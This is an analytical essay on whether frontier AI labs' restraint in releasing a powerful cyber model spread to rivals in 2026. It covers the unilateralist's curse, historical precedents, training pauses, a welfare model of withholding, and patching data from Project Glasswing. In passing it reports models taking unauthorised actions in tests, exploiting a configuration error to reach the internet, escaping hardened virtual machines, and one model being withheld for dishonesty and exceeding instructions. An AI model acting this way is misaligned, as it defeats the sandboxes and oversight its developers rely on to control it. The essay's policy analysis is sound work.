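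In April such a supervisor might have asked why the first group included so few specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems. Anthropic might have had a good answer, perhaps that it could safely support only a few partners at first. It could have explained this in a page, and the organisations left out would have known what they had to do to join.

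## How competitors respond when a rival holds back

When a company withholds a model, even for good reasons, its rivals can still release their own. If one of five developers sells a tool for breaking into computers, attackers can get it even if the other four withhold theirs.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that when any one of several agents can take a step that affects everybody, they will take harmful steps too often, even if they all want the common good. In their model, each agent estimates the value of the step separately, without bias but with random errors. If the step is harmful, the agent most likely to take it is the one that has overestimated its value most. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction has often overvalued the item.

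In the earlier example, five companies decide independently and each has a 90% chance of holding back. Suppose the other 10% is the chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe. The chance that at least one company releases the model is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten companies, it would be about 65%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each company's chance of error and N is the number of companies.

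This calculation depends on the companies' mistakes being independent. In practice they run similar tests, read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would fall back to 10%, but all five would then release at once. If they relied on a shared assessment half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 25%.

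Sharing information can do more than this, because independent errors partly cancel out when companies combine their estimates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the five companies would get these results:

| How the companies decide | Chance that the harmful release goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with independent errors | 41% |
| Each decides alone, but all make the same errors | 10% |
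| A majority vote binds all five | 0.9% |
| The average of their five estimates binds all five | 0.2% |

The last two methods work only if a company follows the result even when it still thinks its own model is safe. The companies would also need to know that they face the same decision, and they may not want to tell competitors what their unreleased models can do.

A company can correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own, however. Its decision to release matters most when every rival has decided against releasing, so it should estimate what the release is probably worth given that all of them judged it harmful. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where the errors in agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent could act on any estimated value above zero, but one of two agents should act only at 0.54 or more, and one of four only at 1 or more. *Rational unilateralists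 aren't so cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, when it affects only those who ignore what they could infer from others' inaction.

This correction was easier than usual with Mythos Preview because Anthropic published its reasons and some of its evidence. OpenAI and Google therefore knew that a competitor had studied such a model and judged a general release too dangerous. A company can often learn little from a rival's silence, since the rival may not have the capability.

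*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse is a problem, arguing that people often invoke it to stop someone from acting and that acting without general consent mostly does good. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. They answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. The objection is weaker for software exploits than for government secrets, because criminals can use an exploit before the public can debate it.

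AI companies also differ from the agents in the model because they profit from releasing things. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting collective action problem, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, as a prisoner's dilemma. Better information would help with the curse, since a company that learned its system was dangerous would hold back. It would help much less with the dilemma, because a company might release a system it knew was dangerous for fear that a rival would do so first.

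### Four possible responses

In the model, each company either acts or does nothing, but a real competitor has more options. It can match the capability and sell it, or offer it to more people than its rival does while keeping some controls. It can hold back too, or dispute the danger and accuse its rival of exaggerating. A company can also do several of these at once, as OpenAI did in 2026.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

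In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was looking for the same neutrons, and suggested keeping such results out of the journals so that Nazi Germany would not see them. He also persuaded colleagues in America, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi, to delay their papers.

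Joliot's group published in March that fission releases neutrons. When physicists in America made a firmer proposal to withhold results, the group replied that it was reasonable but too late, since the American press had already reported related work. Joliot decided to keep publishing, and the physicists in America released the papers they had been holding. His group then estimated in April that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. German physicists wrote to their government about the military possibilities the same month.

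Joliot's refusal only partly fits the curse. He thought secrecy had already failed, and does not seem to have thought a bomb was harmless. Believing that secrecy has failed can be enough to make it fail. Bostrom and colleagues tell a similar story about the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed the same possibility in 1939 and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which helped start Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

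Restraint did eventually spread among physicists studying fission. By the summer of 1940, American journals had agreed to send papers on fission to a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit, which held back the sensitive ones. Europe was at war by then, the physicists shared an enemy, and a few editors controlled most of what they published. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and concluded that the United States had a secret project.

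Biologists coordinated earlier in a technology's development. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The biologists competed for discoveries, but they had no customers to lose to competitors during the pause.

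### GPT-2 and its replicas

OpenAI's GPT-2 is a closer precedent. In February 2019 the company announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and released only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

Outsiders built their own versions without waiting for OpenAI to release the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built what he thought was a replica and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 of computing. Leahy's restraint did not keep such a model off the internet, because someone else who could build one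 judged that publishing it was safe. Bostrom and colleagues would predict this outcome.

Gokaslan and Cohen may well have judged correctly. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the staged release had given people time to prepare or the model had never been very dangerous, and we can't tell which from this episode. Many researchers had accused OpenAI of hype from the start.

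GPT-2 was also far easier to copy than Mythos. OpenAI had described how it trained the model, and two people could reproduce it on a modest budget. In 2026 only a few companies could afford to train a frontier model. That should make restraint easier to coordinate, though each has far more money at stake than Leahy did.

### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security requests, and it could look for flaws in a program without its source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of defenders to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and give the model to the most thoroughly vetted of them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "No one should be in the business of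 picking winners and losers".

That was a clear criticism of Anthropic's approach, and OpenAI did offer its tool more widely. But the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber were vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and heise online's *After Anthropic Mythos* notes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, named no partners. GPT-5.4-Cyber was also weaker than Mythos at finding flaws, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, so OpenAI took a smaller risk with each user it admitted.

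OpenAI also kept some control over what these users did. Those in the highest tier might have to give up the option to stop the company from storing their data. Storing it lets OpenAI look for misuse, but could put off teams that work on classified systems. The Next Web adds that anyone who stole the records might learn about unpatched flaws at many organisations at once.

OpenAI had launched the programme in February, two months before Project Glasswing, so it was not purely a reaction to Anthropic. But the companies were competing for users. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that a week after the launch, OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government. It also began briefing the members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Chris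 Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said its approach would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools.

By early May OpenAI had almost caught up in capability too. The British AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. No model before Mythos had completed it.

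Ten attempts per model are too few to tell which was better. Even if both models had the same 25% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would differ by at least one success in about 79% of such comparisons. The test shows that GPT-5.5 could do what had recently made Mythos unique, though the two models may not have been equal at everything.

Within about a month of Anthropic's decision to withhold its model, OpenAI was selling the public GPT-5.5, which had nearly the same underlying skills but strict safeguards that blocked the most dangerous requests. OpenAI also offered vetted defenders a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which still refused to write malware or steal passwords.

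Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI must have begun work on GPT-5.5 well before 7 April, and Anthropic's decision to hold back did not prompt it. That decision could influence only how OpenAI released the model.

Sam Altman also accused Anthropic that spring of fear-based marketing. He was questioning Anthropic's motives more than the model's abilities, and OpenAI's own behaviour suggests that it took the danger seriously. OpenAI limited its most permissive cyber models to vetted users from the start, and in August it slowed the release of a more powerful model, Astra, citing the model's cyber capabilities.

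### Small models, intruders and open weights

Others looked for ways around the restriction that did not involve training a frontier model. Aisle, one of the security firms that critics of the restriction cite, took flaws that Anthropic had already described, gave the relevant code to small public models, and found that the models could reproduce much of the analysis. This was only a partial replication, because Mythos had searched whole projects, and choosing the right piece of code is a large part of the work. Aisle's result suggests that a patient expert with cheap models could do some of what Mythos did, but not that an amateur could.

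A more direct route is to gain access to the restricted model itself. In April Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had used Mythos Preview without authorisation, apparently through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. This kind of access is less serious than theft of the model's weights, because the developer can find the account and close it. But every organisation with access, and each of its contractors, is another possible way in, so expanding the programme to help more defenders also makes it harder to guard.

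In the long run, the response of open-weight developers matters most, because nobody can withdraw what they publish. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that these developers lag by six months to a year, close to Lambert's six to nine months. If Epoch AI's estimate held for security skills, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and April 2027.

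The average lag may be a poor guide to the lag in any particular skill. Zhang describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Chinese open-weight models did about equally well. Anyone who relied on an average lag of six months would have greatly underestimated that risk.

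Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, showed in October that a company that releases open-weight models can also hold back some capability. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

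A company can't control who uses a model once its weights are public, so removing a skill before release is one of the few ways a company like Moonshot can hold back. The filtering was not very effective here, removing only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. This is unsurprising because Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking skills to general progress in coding and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove. People can also retrain an open model to restore some of what the developer removed.

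Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that companies like to do well on, and said so publicly. Anthropic's example may have influenced the decision, but so may government pressure or the prospect of selling to cautious customers.

### The training pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, and restraint seemed to be getting less likely. The company reasoned that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. OpenAI's policy already allowed it to change its own behaviour in response to a rival's.

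Both companies then stopped some of their training within weeks of each other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Earlier that month, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

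OpenAI's two main reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, both came from its own models. It did not say it was following Anthropic's example from April.

Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI either, and at first said publicly that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic's two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing exactly when the pause began and ended.

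Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' July statement on pacing. The commentator Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the statement, but added that next time the companies should act before a loss of control. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. Amodei's Race to the Top is supposed to work roughly this way, and the example suggests that such a race would stop at the point where more caution would lose customers.

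Each company had a recent accident that could explain its pause, so the timing is weak evidence that one copied the other. Each may still have found it easier to pause because the other had, since it would lose less ground to its nearest competitor. But we can't separate this effect from the effect of the accidents.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 24 October that training had restarted.

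The day before, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing. The company had used its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet. OpenAI therefore had reason to stop training regardless of what Anthropic or Google was doing.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan in September that such pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions. A pause after an accident gives rivals no assurance about what a company will do when nothing has gone wrong.

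### Reactions to Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident had caused it. The delay could also have let rivals gain ground. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest American rival. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

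The effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably much smaller. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports that the group's model estimates a median delay of only two to three days for dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, so the run that begins in January can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime.

The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced at the same time could matter more than the November delay, because it applies to each major new model before that model can help build the next, while the November delay happens once. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

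These estimates measure how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive, not how much safer Anthropic becomes in the meantime. If six weeks of security work prevented someone from stealing its weights, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But by Lifland's figures, one company's restraint gives the world little extra time, so it matters more whether competitors follow.

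OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay, so it can hardly be a considered response to Anthropic's delay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman propose a starting point for shared safety standards and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. By 5 December there was no sign that another company had postponed a training run because Anthropic had, though five days is too short to expect one.

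A clearer case of copying that week went in the other direction. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be a useful assistant (lower is better). He suggested that companies could each adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and promise not to pass a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December and said that he was "responding in kind".

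Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warned that a limit based on loss would have drawbacks. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while making its models much better at breaking into computers. Still, both companies had disclosed data that developers rarely share, and a competitor can see whether its rival has disclosed data in return much more easily than whether it has quietly slowed its research.

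A company that wants rivals to copy its restraint could state that its restraint depends on theirs. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one frontier company stops training more capable models on its own terms, moves the affected staff to safety work and products, and resumes if its rivals do not also pause. He argues, in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, that Alexander's objections to unilateral pauses fail against this conditional version. The first company would risk a limited loss, and its rivals would know that it would resume training if they raced ahead.

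Irving concedes that conditional promises, though easier for companies to make in some ways, are harder in others. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had really paused, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Because of American antitrust law, it would also need to be careful about publicly offering to slow down if a rival does.

Anthropic's November delay has some of these features, including moving staff to safety work. But Amodei made the delay's length depend on Anthropic's security and alignment, not on what competitors did. This gives OpenAI or Google little reason to follow, since Anthropic would presumably resume at the same time whether or not they joined.

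### Whether restraint spread

Competitors responded to Anthropic's restraint most consistently by matching the capability anyway. GPT-5.5 came close within a month, and by October an open-weight developer was reporting high scores on a hacking test. Both results seem to come more from general progress in AI than from any decision to exploit Anthropic's absence from the market. A company deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore consider how close its competitors already are, because withholding it will probably do little to slow them.

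No developer is known to have kept a finished, well-behaved model entirely from the public because a competitor had done so first. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but because the model was dishonest and exceeded its instructions.

Gated access spread much further. Anthropic may have set an example of caution, but it then moved a long way towards OpenAI's method. In April Anthropic offered its model only to chosen organisations. By May OpenAI was selling a public model with safeguards and a more permissive one for vetted defenders. In June Anthropic adopted almost the same arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in October it opened its tiers to applicants, as OpenAI had done from the start.

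We should expect this form of restraint to spread most easily because it costs a company relatively little. The company can keep selling the model, say that it refuses only the most dangerous requests, and charge vetted customers for the rest. Slowing a model's development is much more expensive, and companies have mostly done it after accidents of their own. Anthropic's November delay is the main exception. The best evidence that such delays can spread would be a competitor postponing a model without having had an accident, and explaining that it could wait because Anthropic was waiting too.

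## Whom a delay actually delays

A company that withholds a model delays only the people who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. An intelligence service might steal the weights, train its own model or use a foreign one. A water utility with two IT staff probably has to wait until somebody sells it a tool. If the utility waits longer than the intelligence service, the restriction mostly delays the people it should be helping. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Its inputs are illustrative guesses, so it can't settle whether Anthropic chose well in April, but it shows which facts the answer depends on.

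### Three groups and four policies

The model starts with a developer that has finished an AI system useful for both attack and defence. A social planner, who cares about everyone's welfare rather than the developer's profit, compares ways of releasing it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer shuts them out. Casual attackers have little skill or money and attack only when a tool is cheap and easy to use. Dispersed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that each look after their own systems.

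The planner has four options. Under controlled access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and decides who may use it. With a defender-first window, the developer gives chosen defenders the model early and publishes the weights later. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with hardly any. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will strip the safeguards from published weights, but that some casual attackers won't.

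"Release" in this model always means publishing weights, which Anthropic has not done with Mythos. "Controlled access" covers both hosted and gated models, so it includes the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5, although they reach very different numbers of people.

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time. Commey assumes that each group does so at a constant rate, λ (lambda), so its chance of success next month is the same however long it has waited. The average wait is 1/λ. In the paper's baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of about 13 months. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 a year, which gives about 17 months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and a rival's product, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

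### The advantage that restriction gives adversaries

Commey first compares how much access each group gets over time. Access next year counts for less than access today, and the discount rate ρ (rho) sets how much less. Someone who gets the capability at time T and keeps it for ever has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ today. Averaging this over all the times at which a substitute might turn up gives a group's discounted access under restriction:

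A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Immediate release would give every group the maximum discounted access, 1/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. Under restriction, a group gets the fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of that, where λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes. This fraction rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries keep about 73% of the access that release would have given them, and defenders about 67%.

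The adversaries' advantage is only relative, since restriction still reduces their access by 27%. A planner who feared them enough might accept a larger loss to defenders in return. The advantage reverses if defenders are faster, for instance because they can buy a rival's product that adversaries can't.

### What release adds to each group

A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Release adds nothing for those who would have found one by then, and the model's full usefulness, q, for those who would not. On average it adds:

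q · e^(−λt)

After one year, release adds about 0.39q to sophisticated adversaries and 0.50q to defenders. Casual attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly the whole q. If everyone finds the model equally useful, release therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, and casual attackers most. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many casual attackers there are, how much damage they do, and how well defenders use what they gain.

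The groups may not find the model equally useful. Commey's baseline sets q slightly higher for adversaries (1.10) than for defenders (0.95), which narrows the gap after a year to 0.43 against 0.47. In another example from Commey, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so release adds more to the adversaries than to the defenders.

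Restricting a model has no effect on a state that already has an equally good one. In that case, restriction makes sense only if it prevents enough casual misuse or lasting damage to outweigh what defenders lose.

### When open release overtakes control

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less a restriction keeps from them. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, there is at most one rate of adversary substitution at which open release overtakes controlled access:

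threshold rate = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ (theta) is the advantage of control over release if adversaries never found a substitute, divided by all the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so open release is better if adversaries would take less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, open release is better only if they would take less than four months on average.

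Sometimes there is no threshold, because the better choice doesn't depend on whether or how quickly adversaries find a substitute. Control is better if casual misuse is severe enough or publishing the weights does enough irreversible damage, and release is better if openness brings large enough benefits of other kinds, such as privacy and competition.

Commey also ran a fuller version, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more damage than a small one. It covers 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse, the deterrent effect of safeguards and irreversible losses.

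| Policy | Welfare score at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, nearly as often as safeguarded open weights (33.4%). The window's narrow lead at the baseline disappears if defenders can put published weights to use sooner than adversaries can.

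No policy is best in every case because each avoids a different kind of loss. Control does best when casual misuse is severe and adversaries are slow. It won in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. Safeguarded open weights do best when misuse is moderate and each additional defender adds a lot of protection. Minimal restrictions do best only when misuse is so low that safeguards mainly hinder honest work.

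In this model, the speed of adversaries mattered less than the other benefits of openness. Control's share fell from 25.3% to 12.9% from the slowest to the fastest quarter of that range, but it fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the other benefits grew. People who value openness for its own sake will therefore tend to prefer it, whatever they believe about adversaries.

### The assumptions that matter most

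Commey considers the ranking of those other benefits the most consequential structural assumption. The simulations varied the size of the benefits but kept the policies in the same order.

The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but one release can supply both at once, as Kimi K3 did in July. That would narrow the gap between them, though perhaps not for small defenders. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a hospital could download the weights but be unable to run them.

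A constant rate also describes AI progress poorly, because a substitute for Mythos was unlikely in the first week and became more likely as rivals finished their next models. Finally, Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but the small models that Aisle tested could do part of what Mythos did.

### Winning the race inside a defender-first window

Early access helps only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years. The probability that they finish in time is:

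μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the race had no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In a three-month window, suppose protection takes six months on average, so μ is 2, and adversaries find substitutes at the paper's rate of 0.95. The first part is then 0.68 and the second is 0.52, so defenders succeed about 35% of the time. Adversaries get there first about 17% of the time, and in the remaining 48% the window closes before either is ready. A full year would raise the defenders' chance of success to 64%, but no window of any length could raise it above 68%. In the baseline, Commey assumes faster defenders, with a μ of 2.5, who would succeed within three months about 42% of the time.

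A long window helps little if defenders are slow. In one of Commey's examples, protection takes two years on average and adversaries need only three months, so defenders finish first one time in nine even with an unlimited window.

The formula also covers only a single deployment, while real systems have many flaws. At a μ of 2, a defender has about a 39% chance of installing any given patch within three months. If a hospital needs five such patches and their installation times are independent, it has about a 1% chance of installing all five in that time, and an attacker may need only one gap.

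Anthropic set no end date for its window, but its competitors could end it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. If adversaries needed that long on average, λ would be between 1 and 2. Defenders with a μ of 2 would then win an unlimited race between half and two-thirds of the time.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

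On the defenders' side, Anthropic reported on 22 May that its roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

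Some partners were also fixing flaws faster. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't see the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. The head start probably worked best for these repairs, though the public has the least evidence about them.

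Much more is public about open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a running count of the flaws that Mythos and other Claude models have found there:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week.

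Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest. It sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at their request.

*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes how Anthropic expanded the direct route in October. Projects that sign up get reports as soon as the model produces them. But according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it does least for the maintainers who are furthest behind.

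Direct reports also leave the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos, and only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software, including patching. The credits can help to write patches, but they don't pay anyone to review them.

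### The dispute over how much was fixed

Critics thought the results were poor. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

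Cornelißen traces the disagreement to two different counts. Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws lists 217 as fixed. The company's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger count was 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers had fixed 208 more flaws in two months, not 15, though the backlog grew by either count.

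VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, so it doubts that the discoveries are much use to attackers. But the number would also be this low if a head start had let defenders fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

The number of duplicates in the ledger may be more informative. It rose from 2 in September to more than 1,650 in November, and maintainers had patched at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. If other people are finding the same flaws independently, attackers may be too. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, though, so part of the increase could be due to the timing of updates.

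### How fast open-source defenders really are

These figures allow a rough estimate of μ for open-source software. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, μ would be 26 a year, and a three-month window would succeed about 96% of the time. But the average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed, about one in seven of those reported, and these would naturally be the ones that were quick to fix.

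The later totals imply much slower patching. If the backlog grew steadily between May and November, a flaw waited an average of two and a half years for a patch, a rate of about 0.4 a year. The same three-month window would then be long enough only about 8% of the time.

That is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports concerned minor flaws or false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. If half of the reports needed no fix, the rate would be about 0.9 a year and the window would succeed about 18% of the time. But these calculations count a flaw as fixed when maintainers release a patch, and the patch protects nobody until users install it.

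The two estimates of μ lead to opposite conclusions about whether a short head start can protect open-source software. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how long every reported flaw has waited for a patch, broken down by severity and including flaws that are still unpatched.

### What nobody has measured

Glasswing also gives some idea of the defenders' reach, with about 200 organisations by June and 680 open-source projects by November. It shows very little about how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Commey cites tests by the British AI Security Institute in July that found leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months a year before. But a model's release date doesn't show when a particular adversary can use it, and no public test measures theft.

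No one has measured how long a typical hospital or utility needs to find, pay for and legally use a substitute. The number of casual attackers whom open release would newly enable is also unknown, and it strongly affects which policy wins in the simulations. Among the unknowns, Commey also lists how much protection is gained by admitting more defenders, how often safeguards block legitimate security work, as they did at Hugging Face, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes flaws found with AI to the organisations that need to fix them. It could record repair times, but the announcement included none.

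### The older problem of disclosing a flaw

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of this problem. Someone who finds a flaw can publish it immediately, which warns users but also helps attackers, or tell the software's maker privately and wait. By convention, researchers publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how long the wait before disclosure should be. A software company bears only part of the harm that a flaw does to its customers, so it tends to patch more slowly than is best for society. A deadline makes it patch faster, so a social planner would set a shorter one than the company would like. Commey's window has the same structure: an adversary obtaining a substitute corresponds to someone else discovering the flaw, and a chosen defender's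 protection corresponds to the company's patch.

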